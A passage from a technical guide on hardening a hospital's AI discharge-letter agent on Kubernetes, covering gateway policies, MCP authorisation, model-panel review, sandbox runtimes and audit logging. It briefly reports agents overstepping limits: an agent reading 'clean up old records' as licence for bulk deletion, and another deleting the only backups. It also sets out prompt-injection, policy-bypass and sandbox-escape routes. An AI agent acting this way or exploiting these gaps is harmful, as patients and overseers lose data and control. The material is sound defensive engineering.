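    input.token.act.sub == "system:serviceaccount:discharge:agent"
    input.token.sub in data.ward_doctors
    input.tool in {"read_record", "save_draft"}
    input.args.patient == input.token.patient
}
```

The gateway verifies the token's signature, audience and lifetime, and compares the certificate with `act`, before it evaluates the rule. The last line of the condition blocks a call for `P-2077` in Mr A's session, as well as a call with a wildcard. Without that line, the rule would only list permitted tools, and the agent could read any record. Steinder and Franke describe how a wildcard might get into a call when an agent takes the instruction "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion.

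A missing value can bypass a prohibition here, as it can in an admission rule. If the hospital wrote a rule to refuse calls where the two patients differ, Rego would allow a call that names no patient, which a tool server might treat as a request for all patients. A value of the wrong type can also bypass a prohibition. Podala Narasimha's sample policy refuses to scale a workload to the number 0, but in Rego the text `"0"` is not equal to that number. If the tool server accepted text, the call could get past the prohibition in a production namespace, leaving only human approval to stop it. The gateway should therefore check every argument against the tool's declared format first, and forward exactly the values it checked.

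Some arguments are free text, which rules of this kind cannot check. For example, a question to the search index about penicillin reactions might return a letter about another patient, so the index has to filter its results by the patient in the token. These rules also cannot check the code that the agent sends to the sandbox, which is why the sandbox has no route to patient data.

Tool responses also pass through the gateway, which can limit their size, strip formatting that attackers use to hide instructions, and label the text as quoted data. Podala Narasimha regards these measures as hygiene because they make an injection less likely but don't prevent it.

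#### Pinned tool descriptions

The model chooses a tool by reading tool descriptions. Schneider warns that the operator of a remote tool server can change these descriptions at any time without the user doing anything. When users install tools as packages, the changes come in updates that few people inspect.

Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a hash of each tool's description and input format when someone approves the tool. If the hash later differs, the gateway blocks the server until a person reviews the change. It also rejects a new tool whose name is confusingly similar to an existing one, since the model might call the wrong one. The hash doesn't cover what the tool does, so a compromised server can keep its approved description and return false lab results. The hospital therefore still needs signed images and the network rules.

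#### Approval of one exact call

The hospital wants a doctor to approve each draft before the records server saves it, and the agent must not be able to forge or reuse that approval. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway holds the call and shows a person the requester, the reason and the exact arguments. The approval expires and is valid for only one combination of tool and arguments, identified by a hash.

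In the hospital the front end displays the draft, but it has no connection to the gateway. A signature avoids the need for one:

1. Dr Osei corrects the draft and approves it.
2. The front end computes a hash of the tool name, the patient and the text on her screen. It signs the hash with its own key, adding a random number and an expiry time five minutes ahead.
3. The agent sends the gateway the save request together with the signed approval.
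4. The gateway computes the hash of the request it received. It forwards the call only if the hashes match, the approval is still valid and nobody has used it before.

If the agent shows the doctor one text and tries to save another, the hashes differ. The key is in the front end's pod, where the agent can't use it.

#### Rate limits

Limiting calls reduces the damage from an agent that repeats itself, whether or not there is an attacker. Podala Narasimha thinks runaway loops are the most likely harm in practice. Thakker told Help Net Security that agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours.

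If a normal draft takes about 15 tool calls, the hospital might stop a session at 40. It might also stop one after three refused requests for other patients' records, since repeated refusals can mean that planted text is steering the agent. The current version of MCP has no sessions, so the gateway has to count calls and refusals by the doctor and patient named in the token. If several copies of the gateway are running, they need to share one count. A limit does little against slow theft, because an attacker who takes one record a day stays below any limit that lets doctors work.

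### What the MCP specification requires

MCP's authorisation rules changed on 28 July 2026 with the protocol's fifth release, which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the same day. Authorisation remains optional, so a tool server that accepts calls from anyone can still conform to the protocol. The rules cover connections over HTTP, while a server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment.

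For a server that does support authorisation, the main requirements are:

| Requirement | Effect in the hospital |
|---|---|
| The client names the intended server in every token request | The `resource` line in the agent's request contains the gateway's address |
| The server accepts only tokens issued for it, and answers an invalid or expired one with error 401 | The gateway refuses a token meant for the records server |
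| The client sends the token with every request, in a header and never in the web address | Tokens stay out of logs that record addresses |
| The server never passes the client's token on to another service | The gateway has to obtain a second token for the records server |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) bans forwarding tokens and recommends short-lived ones. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains the ban. A service behind the gateway might accept a forwarded token as validated when the gateway had not validated it, and its log could record the wrong program as the caller.

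The same guidance covers identifiers that a server issues for continuing earlier work, such as a draft number. Knowing the number must not count as proof of identity. When the agent asks to continue draft 5518, the records server should check that the draft belongs to the doctor named in the token.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements in the July release and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. One is a check that an authorisation response comes from the expected identity provider. Another says that when a token lacks a required right, the server should return error 403 and list the rights it needs. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that adds those rights to the ones it already had. An agent's rights can therefore grow during a session, and a planted instruction could trigger the request. The hospital should set the agent's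 maximum rights in the identity provider and refuse anything beyond them.

None of these rules limits which patient a call may concern. The specification lets a server work out the required rights from a call's arguments, but leaves that to the server.

### When the gateway is the deputy

A gateway that holds the credentials for every tool is an attractive target and can become a confused deputy. Thakker argues that it concentrates an agent's authority without removing any of it. A hijacked agent can misuse a credential without seeing it if the gateway attaches that credential to whatever the agent requests. If all agents share one credential behind the gateway, the tool servers' logs don't show which agent made a call.

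His remedy is to give each agent its own identity, issue a short-lived credential for each call, and list the destinations where the proxy may send it. Token exchange partly does this. The gateway has no standing permission to read patient records and needs a doctor's token to get one for the records server. If an attacker takes over the gateway while 40 sessions are in progress, they can reach the records of at most 40 patients, plus those of any sessions that start before someone notices. With a permanent credential, the attacker could read every record in the hospital.

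The records server adds a second check by verifying the identity provider's signature itself and looking up in its own data whether Dr Osei treats Mr A. A faulty rule in the gateway then exposes nothing by itself. This works only if the two checks are separate, because a mistake in a shared rule file would defeat both. If different teams maintain the rules, however, they may drift apart. Podala Narasimha lists such drift as a remaining risk and wants the policies tested for consistency.

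The objection still holds for the identity provider, which can issue a token for any doctor and any patient. A hospital already depends on it for staff logins, so the gateway adds no new point of total failure, but an attacker who took over the provider could now reach the assistant's tools as well.

### A permitted call can still be wrong

Suppose a referral letter wrongly states that Mr A has stopped taking his blood thinner. The agent reads his record for the right doctor, leaves the drug out of its draft, and asks to save the draft in his file. Every rule in this section permits these calls. Podala Narasimha concedes that a policy can forbid arguments known to be harmful but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise.

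One partial answer is to make mistakes reversible. Steinder and Franke want platforms to sort tool calls by whether they can be undone, can be compensated for, or are final, and to require extra authorisation for the final ones. Podala Narasimha wants every tool that makes a change to be paired with one that proposes it. The hospital's `save_draft` only proposes a change, since a draft has no effect until the doctor signs it, but someone still has to notice that the blood thinner is missing.

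#### Human review or a panel of models

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose having a panel of language models review an agent's planned changes. In their example, an agent that has to free disk space misunderstands a folder named "active". It runs a command it has permission to use and deletes the only backups from which the database could be restored. In the proposed design, the agent submits the planned change and the evidence behind it to between two and seven reviewing models, depending on the risk. The models come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto a change. They can read but not act. A webhook in the cluster admits the change only if it has a valid set of signed votes.

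He and Yu tested a prototype on invented infrastructure changes. The main results come from 370 of them, 250 safe and 120 unsafe, with five runs each:

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in Rego | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, reviewing its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |
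| A person | Not tested | Not tested |

The panel's 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 runs. Its median delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds. The difference between the full panel and several copies of one model suggests that variety among reviewers matters more than how many there are. In a simulation where all the reviewers tended to fail on the same cases, the panel approved 8.4% of the unsafe changes.

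These figures are weaker evidence than they look. He and Yu generated the cases from templates, wrote the fixed rules used for comparison and checked the labels themselves. They recognise that an attacker could plant text to sway the reviewers, but they did not set out to study such attacks. The rate could be far higher against an attacker who keeps adjusting the text, as it was for the 12 published defences that Willison reported on. Nobody has shown that the results apply to medical letters.

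Even if they did, most alarms would be false. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a serious error. Of 1,000 drafts, the panel would stop nearly all of the 10 bad ones, but also about 31 of the 990 good ones. A doctor who finds nothing wrong in three out of four stopped drafts may soon stop checking them closely.

The same literature has even less evidence on human review. He and Yu argue that reviewers who see dozens of harmless requests an hour approve them carelessly, and Podala Narasimha also expects approval fatigue, but neither paper measured it. He and Yu assume that review by an on-call engineer adds a median delay of 12 minutes, and two hours in the slowest 1% of cases. Those delays don't fit a doctor who already has the draft open.

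The hospital should keep the doctor's review, because a doctor who knows the patient can notice information missing from every document the models read. It could add a panel that marks doubtful passages for the doctor but cannot approve anything. It would be simpler, and probably more helpful, for the records server to insert the medicine and allergy lists from the patient's record and for the model to write only the narrative. A false line in a letter could then no longer remove the blood thinner from the list, though the record could still be out of date.

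## Isolate pods that run model-written code

The tool gateway can't predict what a program will do in the code sandbox. The hospital has to assume that one of these programs will eventually attack the node it runs on, and most of the earlier protections depend on that node.

### What an attacker gains from a node

Each node has one operating-system kernel, the software that controls memory, files and network connections. Ordinary containers on the node share this kernel, which also limits what each one can access. gVisor's *Security Model* describes how the Dirty Cow flaw let a program break such limits by opening a particular file and running competing threads until it controlled a page of system memory. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, says that a kernel bug in one container affects every container that shares the kernel.

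A program that takes over the kernel also gets past the hospital's other rules:

| Protection | What runs on the node | What an attacker who controls the node can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity tokens | The kubelet fetches and stores them | Use the tokens of every pod there and request new ones |
| Network policies | The network plugin filters traffic | Switch off the filters on that node |
| Service mesh | Proxies hold private keys | Copy those keys |
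| Admission rules | Nothing; the API server evaluates them | Start containers without sending the API server a request |

Docker's president, Mark Cavage, said containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand" while announcing a product that uses virtual machines instead (Help Net Security, *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails*, 2026).

### gVisor and Kata Containers

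A pod's `runtimeClassName` field selects the software that runs its containers. Two widely used alternatives to the default add a second barrier between the containers and the node's kernel.

gVisor places a separate program, the Sentry, between the container and the kernel. Suppose a calculation in the sandbox opens a file:

1. The calculation makes a system call, the normal way for a program to ask a kernel for something.
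2. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry, which has its own implementation of every system call it supports.
3. The Sentry asks a helper process, the Gofer, for access to the file. (A faster setting, directfs, lets the Sentry open files itself.)
4. The Sentry returns the result to the calculation.

The Sentry still needs the host kernel for some work, but it can make only a short list of system calls. To escape the sandbox, an attacker would usually have to find a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the few kernel functions it can reach. The drawback is that a program will fail if it needs a kernel feature the Sentry lacks.

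Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine for each pod, with its own kernel. The model-written code's system calls go to that guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it controls only the virtual machine. To reach the node, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the software that provides the virtual hardware. Version 4.0 came out on 22 July with a new default runtime written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, according to the OpenInfra Foundation's *Kata Containers 4.0 Cements the Project's Role as the Open Source Standard* (2026).

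| | gVisor | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the program's system calls | The Sentry, an ordinary process on the node | A Linux kernel inside the virtual machine |
| Needs virtualisation hardware | No | Yes, which rules out some cloud machines |
| Compatibility | Only what the Sentry implements | Close to ordinary Linux |

Sources disagree about whether Kata Containers or gVisor is safer. *Kata Containers vs gVisor*, published by the hosting company Northflank, calls Kata the stronger choice against deliberate escape attempts because hardware enforces the boundary. gVisor's developers say that virtual machines depend on code that imitates hardware devices, which can be more complex than a simple system call and just as exploitable. The answer depends on how much of that code an installation exposes.

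Neither runtime reliably stops side-channel attacks, in which a program infers its neighbours' data from the behaviour of a shared processor. Running sensitive pods on different machines from the model-written code reliably prevents these attacks.

The hospital chooses gVisor because the calculations need few kernel features and gVisor runs on ordinary cloud machines. It would choose Kata if the sandbox had to use a GPU or run software that gVisor doesn't support.

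### Start times and running costs

Recent figures come from different machines and programs, so they show the size of the overhead but can't rank the two runtimes precisely.

| | gVisor | Virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Extra start time | Milliseconds (Northflank) | 150 to 300 ms for Kata (Northflank) |
| Network | 2 to 5 ms for each new TCP connection | Network-heavy tool calls took 39% longer |
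| Files | 20 to 40% overhead on sequential reads | Disk-heavy tool calls took no longer |
| A whole agent task | No figure | 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, or 7% longer |

The other gVisor figures are from *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents on Kubernetes. The other virtual-machine figures are from *Airlock* (2026), which measured a sandbox of its own design rather than Kata. Local processing in that test took 33% longer, but more than 70% of each task was spent waiting for the model, so the user would notice a much smaller slowdown. A busy web server has no such wait to mask the slowdown. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a test on Arm processors, Kata had the lowest web-server throughput of any runtime tested at almost every file size.

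When a draft takes many seconds, the hospital can ignore these differences. Loading libraries and data can take longer than starting the runtime. *Readie* (2026) addresses this by copying each new sandbox from a snapshot that already has the likely libraries in memory. The hospital needs only a few libraries, which are already in its image, and can start some sandboxes in advance.

### When the pod needs a GPU

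A program uses a GPU through a driver in the node's kernel. gVisor can't replace the manufacturer's driver with its own code, so it forwards a set of known requests to the real driver. The program may therefore still be able to exploit a flaw in that driver. gVisor also supports only certain driver versions.

Kata can assign the GPU to the virtual machine, which runs the driver in its guest kernel. The hospital can then share that GPU with other pods only if the hardware can be divided. In the OpenInfra Foundation's announcement, NVIDIA says its GPU support carries over fully to Kata 4.0.

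*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reports from Microsoft's monitoring of production clusters that GPU nodes often run with privileged access because the hardware setup requires it. An attacker who compromises a container there frequently gains control of the node without an escape technique. The hospital's code sandbox doesn't need a GPU, so it should never run on the model server's node.

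### The Agent Sandbox project

A Deployment suits identical pods that run indefinitely, but the hospital wants a fresh sandbox for each drafting session. Agent Sandbox, an official Kubernetes subproject, manages such short-lived pods. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced it in November 2025. It adds four kinds of object:

| Object | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | One pod with a stable name and, if needed, storage that survives a restart |
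| SandboxTemplate | A reusable specification for sandboxes |
| SandboxWarmPool | A number of sandboxes started in advance from a template |
| SandboxClaim | A request for one sandbox from a pool |

When a program creates a claim, the project's controller hands over a waiting sandbox and starts a replacement. Kubernetes (2026) says this effectively removes the start-up delay. Royal and Hockin (2026) report in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* that Google's managed version can hand out 300 sandboxes a second, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. These are Google's own figures, and a hospital will never need that rate.

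Agent Sandbox's installation guide uses version 1.0.2, but the API is still labelled `v1beta1`. Many examples, including Podala Narasimha's and some of the project's own, use the older `v1alpha1`. An early release candidate with the new API couldn't convert existing objects, so a team with an old installation should read the upgrade notes before upgrading.

Agent Sandbox relies on a separate runtime, gVisor or Kata, to isolate pods from the host kernel. The project's introductory example doesn't specify one, so on most clusters it starts an ordinary container without that isolation.

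### The hospital's code sandbox, field by field

The hospital replaces the sandbox's Deployment with this template:

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata:
  name: code-sandbox
  namespace: discharge
spec:
  networkPolicy:
    ingress:
    - from:
      - podSelector:
          matchLabels: {app: tool-gateway}
      ports:
      - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
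    egress: []
  podTemplate:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: code-sandbox}
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      serviceAccountName: code-sandbox
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      nodeSelector:
        node-restriction.kubernetes.io/pool: sandbox
      tolerations:
      - {key: pool, operator: Equal, value: sandbox, effect: NoSchedule}
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
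        runAsUser: 1000
        seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
      containers:
      - name: runner
        image: registry.hospital.example/code-sandbox@sha256:<digest>
        volumeMounts:
        - {name: scratch, mountPath: /workspace}
        - {name: cluster-keys, mountPath: /etc/cluster-keys, readOnly: true}
        resources:
          limits: {memory: 1Gi, ephemeral-storage: 512Mi, cpu: "1"}
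        securityContext:
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
      volumes:
      - name: scratch
        emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 256Mi}
      - name: cluster-keys
        configMap: {name: cluster-keys}
```

| Field | Effect |
|---|---|
| `runtimeClassName` | Runs the pod under gVisor; the hospital's admission rule rejects the pod without it |
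| `automountServiceAccountToken` | Keeps the default token out of the pod |
| `networkPolicy` | Lets only the gateway connect, and lets the sandbox open no connections |
| `nodeSelector`, `tolerations` | Place the pod on nodes reserved for sandboxes |
| `readOnlyRootFilesystem` | Stops a program from altering the installed software; it can write only to the scratch directory |
| `limits` | Stop a runaway program from starving the node of processor time, memory or disk space |
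| `cluster-keys` | Holds the public keys for checking the gateway's token |

The `networkPolicy` field needs the most attention. If an engineer leaves it out, the controller creates a default policy that blocks internal addresses but allows connections to the whole public internet, according to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*. Because network policies only add permissions, the hospital's `refuse-all` policy would not override the default. Royal and Hockin describe the product's network policy as "default-deny", so an administrator could easily assume that outgoing traffic is blocked too.

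A pod's resource limits don't cover the number of processes. The administrator has to cap that number in the kubelet's configuration, or a program could start processes until the node runs out of process IDs.

Agent Sandbox's sample *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* requires most of these settings and covers start-up and debugging containers as well as the main ones. It doesn't require read-only files or forbid old token Secrets. It also checks Sandbox objects rather than pods, so someone could avoid it by creating a pod directly. The hospital's own rules, which apply to pods, should therefore stay in place. When a policy rejects a sandbox made from a template, the error appears in the controller's log, so engineers need to look there if a claim never gets its sandbox.

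#### From claim to deletion

The hospital keeps five sandboxes ready and creates one claim for each drafting session:

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxWarmPool
metadata:
  name: code-sandbox
  namespace: discharge
spec:
  replicas: 5
  sandboxTemplateRef: {name: code-sandbox}
  updateStrategy: {type: Recreate}
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxClaim
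metadata:
  name: draft-5518
  namespace: discharge
spec:
  warmPoolRef: {name: code-sandbox}
  lifecycle:
    shutdownTime: "2026-10-07T09:30:00Z"
    shutdownPolicy: Delete
```

1. The gateway creates the claim when the agent first requests a calculation.
2. The controller assigns a waiting sandbox and writes its address into the claim's status.
3. The gateway sends this session's calculations to that address.
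4. When the session ends, the gateway deletes the claim, and Kubernetes deletes the sandbox and its files.
5. If the gateway crashes first, the controller deletes both at the shutdown time. A claim without this time never expires.

Deleting the sandbox after each session keeps one patient's lab values out of the next session and removes anything a hostile program left behind. The `Recreate` setting replaces waiting sandboxes when the template changes. By default the pool keeps them, so after a security fix the next five sessions would still get the old image.

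The gateway now needs a token for the API server, a network rule to reach it, and an RBAC role for SandboxClaims in `discharge`. This role is much safer than permission to create pods because, by default, a claim can't add environment variables or storage, or set the `app` label that the network rules use. The gateway must not have permission to create Sandbox or SandboxTemplate objects, because these contain a full pod specification, including the service account. The hospital's admission rule on who may use a service account has to cover both kinds.

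### What the cloud providers manage

| | Amazon EKS | Azure AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated runtime | None; customers install gVisor or Kata | Kata, on nodes that run Azure Linux | gVisor |
| Value of `runtimeClassName` | Chosen by the customer | `kata-vm-isolation` | `gvisor` |
| Agent Sandbox | Open-source version | Open-source version | Managed add-on, generally available since 20 May 2026 |
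| Who maintains the runtime | The customer | Microsoft | Google |

Podala Narasimha compiled the Amazon and Azure entries from provider documentation in late 2026. He notes that availability varies by region and cluster version, so customers should confirm it for their own clusters. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox CRDs* documents the same template and claim objects for Google's service, but the hospital would have to use Google's node label and toleration.

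With Amazon's service, the hospital's team would have to install every gVisor or Kata security update itself. The service is not necessarily less secure, but a managed runtime is a better choice for a team without time for those updates.

### Block the node's cloud credentials

A program may be able to get cloud credentials without escaping its container. Cloud machines can reach a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, which gives them information about themselves and temporary credentials for their cloud identity. Pods can often reach it too. If the node's identity can read storage buckets, any program that gets its credentials can also read those buckets, even from outside the cluster unless the provider restricts where the credentials work.

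Sharma and Sedai reconstructed an attack on an Azure cluster in which a malicious software package started inside a model-serving pod, and cloud credentials left the cluster 86 seconds later. The attacker used no known software flaw or container escape. Legitimate AI workloads also call the metadata service, and they found the malicious requests indistinguishable from normal ones. Blocking access to the service is therefore more dependable than detecting misuse.

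The hospital uses several measures:

- The sandbox's empty egress list should block the address. Network plugins differ in how they handle traffic to the node itself, so an engineer should try the address from inside a sandbox.
- Pod Security Admission already keeps pods in `discharge` off the node's own network.
- On Amazon, the administrator requires the newer version of the service and limits its replies to one network hop, so they don't reach ordinary pods. On Google's service, workload identity federation gives pods a replacement that doesn't return the node's credentials.
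- The node's cloud identity gets only the permissions the node needs, such as downloading images.

The records server still gets its database credential by exchanging its own token, so none of the seven workloads needs the node's identity.

### Separate nodes or a separate cluster

gVisor can have flaws too, so the hospital should limit what an attacker would find on the node after an escape. Separate nodes are the simpler way. The administrator adds a taint to the sandbox nodes, which keeps away every pod that doesn't explicitly tolerate it. The node selector keeps sandboxes off all other nodes. Both are necessary, since a toleration permits a pod to use the reserved nodes but doesn't confine it there. Kubernetes can prevent kubelets from changing labels with the prefix `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/`. If the other six workloads select their nodes by a label of this kind, an attacker can't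 relabel a captured node to attract them.

After an escape, the attacker would then find no token for the records server or the gateway. But the node would still hold tokens for programs that run on every node, such as log collectors and the network plugin. If one of their service accounts can read every Secret in the cluster, the attacker can too, and separate nodes add little protection. The hospital should check these accounts' permissions before relying on node separation.

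A separate cluster has its own API server, database and signing keys, so the main cluster rejects tokens stolen from it unless someone has configured the main cluster to trust them. The separate cluster should also have its own cloud account, because an overly broad role in a shared account could give access to both clusters. Operators then have a second cluster to upgrade and a second set of rules to maintain. The gateway's network policy would have to list IP addresses instead of pod labels. The token check can stay the same, because the sandbox needs only the main cluster's public keys.

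| Consideration | Separate nodes are enough if ... | Use a separate cluster if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the code | The hospital's own agent writes it for limited tasks | Outsiders submit code, or the model is supposed to practise attacks |
| Outgoing connections | The sandbox has none | It needs the internet or a package mirror |
| Programs on every node | Their accounts have few rights | They can read Secrets or create pods across the cluster |
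| Harm from losing the whole cluster | The hospital could recover from it | It would stop care or expose records on a large scale |
| Staff | One team maintains one cluster | The team can keep two clusters patched |

Any one answer in the right-hand column can justify a second cluster, except the answer in the last row, which is a condition for running that cluster safely. The discharge assistant's code is limited and has no way out of the sandbox, so separate nodes are a reasonable start if the programs that run on every node have few permissions. If the main cluster also ran the hospital's intensive-care software, the sandbox should move to its own cluster, or to a provider's sandbox service if the team couldn't maintain a second cluster.

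## Test the rules and shut a workload down

An engineer can't tell from reading the policies in `discharge` whether the cluster enforces them. The hospital therefore needs a test that attempts both permitted and forbidden actions, logs that show who did what, and a rehearsed way to stop a misbehaving workload.

### Try all 42 pairs

The first part of the test tries a call between every ordered pair of workloads. The six calls in the permission table should succeed, and the other 36 should fail.

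Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* (2021) describes how the project tests network plugins. The test starts nine pods and first confirms that they can all reach each other without any policy, so that a crashed server isn't mistaken for a blocked connection. After each change to the policies, it tries every connection again and compares the results with the expected ones.

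The hospital can copy this method on a test cluster. It can't switch its policies off in the working cluster, but it can check that each of the six called services is running by sending a request from that service's one permitted caller. An engineer can check the front end in a browser.

In the working cluster, test pods should not carry the workloads' labels, because a pod labelled `records-server` would receive some of the gateway's real calls. A debugging container inside the existing pod is safer, and the same network policies apply to it because it shares the pod's address. The image rule has to permit one signed test image for this. The engineer also has to replace the pods afterwards, because Kubernetes can't remove a debugging container from a running pod. For the code sandbox, the gateway can send a test program instead.

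With sidecar proxies, a forbidden call can pass a simple connection check because the caller's own proxy accepts the connection before it tries to reach the other pod. The test therefore has to wait for a response from the called service. When testing a forbidden call, it should use the other pod's IP address, because a failed name lookup could look like a blocked connection.

| Result | Likely cause |
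|---|---|
| All 42 calls succeed | The plugin doesn't enforce policies, or the policies are in the wrong namespace |
| One caller can't reach anything | Its egress rules, its DNS rule or a fault in the plugin |
| Nobody can reach one service | The service is down, or its ingress rule has the wrong label |
| One forbidden call succeeds | Another policy permits it, or a label is wrong |
| Results differ between nodes | One node has outdated rules |

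The Kubernetes developers once saw every connection from one namespace fail when all should have worked. That pattern led them to a bug in the OVN Kubernetes plugin. They also describe Cyclonus, a tool that generates policies to test the plugin itself. Their sample run had 112 test cases. The hospital could check that Cyclonus supports current versions, then use it before changing plugins.

The test should wait after a policy change, because the Kubernetes API doesn't show when a plugin has applied it. The sample configuration for Cyclonus sets a 15-second wait.

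### Submit one forbidden pod per rule

To test the admission rules, the engineer writes one pod manifest for each violation and submits it with `kubectl create --dry-run=server`. The API server runs its admission checks but stores nothing, so a forbidden pod never starts even if the rule fails to reject it.

| Fault in the test pod | If the API server admits it, check |
|---|---|
| A privileged container | The namespace's `enforce` label |
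| The service account `default` | Whether the policy has a binding set to `Deny` |
| The label `tool-gateway` on a pod that runs as `code-sandbox` | Whether the binding selects `discharge` |
| The agent's image under the gateway's account | The list of approved images |
| A code sandbox with a projected token | Whether the rule covers every kind of volume |
| A code sandbox without `runtimeClassName` | How the expression treats a missing field |
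| An unsigned image, then an unsigned model file | Whether Kyverno's rule covers both fields |

The error message has to match the intended rule, because a pod with a second fault might be refused for that fault instead, and if Kyverno is down, the API server refuses both signed and unsigned images. The engineer should also submit a correct pod for each workload, because a rule that refuses everything would pass all the other tests.

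### Present bad tokens and ask for the wrong record

These tests need invented patients and a test account at the identity provider.

| Test | Correct result | Another result points to |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the model server with a valid token | Accepted | Outdated public keys or a wrong issuer |
| It uses the same token after expiry | Error 401 | A missing check of `exp`, or a cached decision |
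| It uses a token with the audience `tool-gateway` | Error 401 | A missing audience check |
| In a session for patient A, it asks for patient B | The gateway refuses | A rule that doesn't compare the two patients, or an exchange that changed the `patient` field |
| The gateway presents a token for patient B and a doctor who doesn't treat B | The records server refuses | A records server that relies on the gateway's check |

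Many token libraries tolerate about a minute of clock difference, so the engineer should wait two minutes after expiry before the second test. The last test matters because the gateway's comparison passes, so only the records server can stop the call.

The hospital could run all the tests before launch and after every change to the rules, the network plugin, the mesh or the Kubernetes version. The tests that submit forbidden pods or make calls from the code sandbox don't disrupt anything, so a nightly job can repeat them and raise an alert if any result changes. Tests that request other workloads' tokens belong on the test cluster, because an attacker who took over a job that can request those tokens could use any identity in `discharge`.

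### Log each decision

The API server logs no requests unless an administrator supplies an audit policy, according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*. The policy's rules set how much to record, and the first rule that matches a request applies. At the `Metadata` level, the log contains the sender, time, verb and object. `Request` adds the content of the request, and `RequestResponse` also adds the response.

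More detail isn't always safer. A TokenReview request contains the token under review, so logging its content would fill the log with usable credentials. The hospital's policy avoids this:

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
rules:
- level: Metadata
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["secrets", "serviceaccounts/token"]
  - group: authentication.k8s.io
    resources: ["tokenreviews"]
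- level: Request
  namespaces: ["discharge"]
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
- level: Metadata
```

The log can also record the reason for an authorisation decision and the policy, binding and expression behind an admission failure, using fields listed in Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations*. To record the admission failures, the hospital adds `Audit` beside `Deny` in its bindings.

An attacker who takes over the control plane could edit a log file there, so the API server should also send entries to a system outside the cluster. By default, it sends them in batches and drops new ones when its 10,000-entry buffer is full. The metric `apiserver_audit_error_total` counts lost entries. A stricter mode, `blocking-strict`, rejects requests that the server can't log on arrival. The sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation skips logging on arrival, so an administrator who copied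 it would lose that protection.

To follow a call between pods, the hospital also needs logs from other sources:

| Source | What it should record |
|---|---|
| API audit log | Changes to the cluster, and who requested each service account token |
| Identity provider | Each exchange, with the identifiers of the old and new tokens |
| Mesh proxies | The caller's SPIFFE ID, the called service, the path and the result |
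| Tool gateway | Doctor, agent, tool, patient, decision and token identifier |
| Records server | Doctor, patient, type of data read and token identifier |

agentgateway, the proxy for tool calls, can log token claims, the caller's TLS identity and the name of the tool. Its entries also include a trace ID, a number that programs pass along with a request so that their log entries can be matched. One call may leave several entries. In Tyk, another gateway product, a single tool call can produce two, and only the first names the tool. An investigator who ignored the shared trace ID might count two reads.

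A trace ID is convenient but weak evidence, because the agent passes it on and, if hijacked, could substitute one from another session. The agent can't alter a signed token without invalidating it, so the hospital should have its identity provider put a unique identifier (`jti`) in every token and use these identifiers to confirm the trail.

Logs can also expose patient data. AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* describes log entries that omit the contents of requests and responses. The hospital needs to log the patient number to investigate a wrong read, but it can leave out the lab values.

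### Trace one record read

Suppose Mr A asks who read his lab results on the morning of 7 October. The hospital's logs contain these entries, with invented token identifiers:

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Front end | Dr Osei requests a summary for P-1041 |
| 09:00:00 | Identity provider | Issues token T1 for Dr Osei and P-1041, with the agent as audience |
| 09:00:01 | Mesh | The front end calls the agent |
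| 09:00:04 | Identity provider | Exchanges T1 for T2, with the agent as actor; the agent proves its identity with service account token K7 |
| 09:00:04 | Tool gateway | Permits `read_record` for P-1041 under T2 |
| 09:00:05 | Identity provider | Exchanges T2 for T3, with the records server as audience |
| 09:00:05 | Mesh | The tool gateway calls the records server |
| 09:00:05 | Records server | Returns P-1041's lab results under T3 |

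The investigator starts with the records server's entry, which shows T3, and uses the identity provider's log to trace T3 back to T2 and T1. The front end obtained T1 for Dr Osei.

The API audit log shows whether the agent's own credential was genuine. The investigator searches the field `authentication.kubernetes.io/issued-credential-id` for the credential ID K7 to find who requested the token. The requester should be the kubelet on the agent's node. If it was a person, that person created the token by hand and may have impersonated the agent. Earlier entries show who last changed the agent's Deployment and which image it ran.

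The investigator can't tell from these logs why the model requested the lab results. To find a planted instruction, the investigator needs the text the model received. The hospital could keep that text for a limited time under the same access rules as patient records.

Recent activity may also be missing from the logs. In Istio's ambient mode, the node's proxy, ztunnel, writes its normal log entry only when a connection ends, according to its documentation, so a long transfer may not appear until it finishes.

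### Monitor running pods from the kernel

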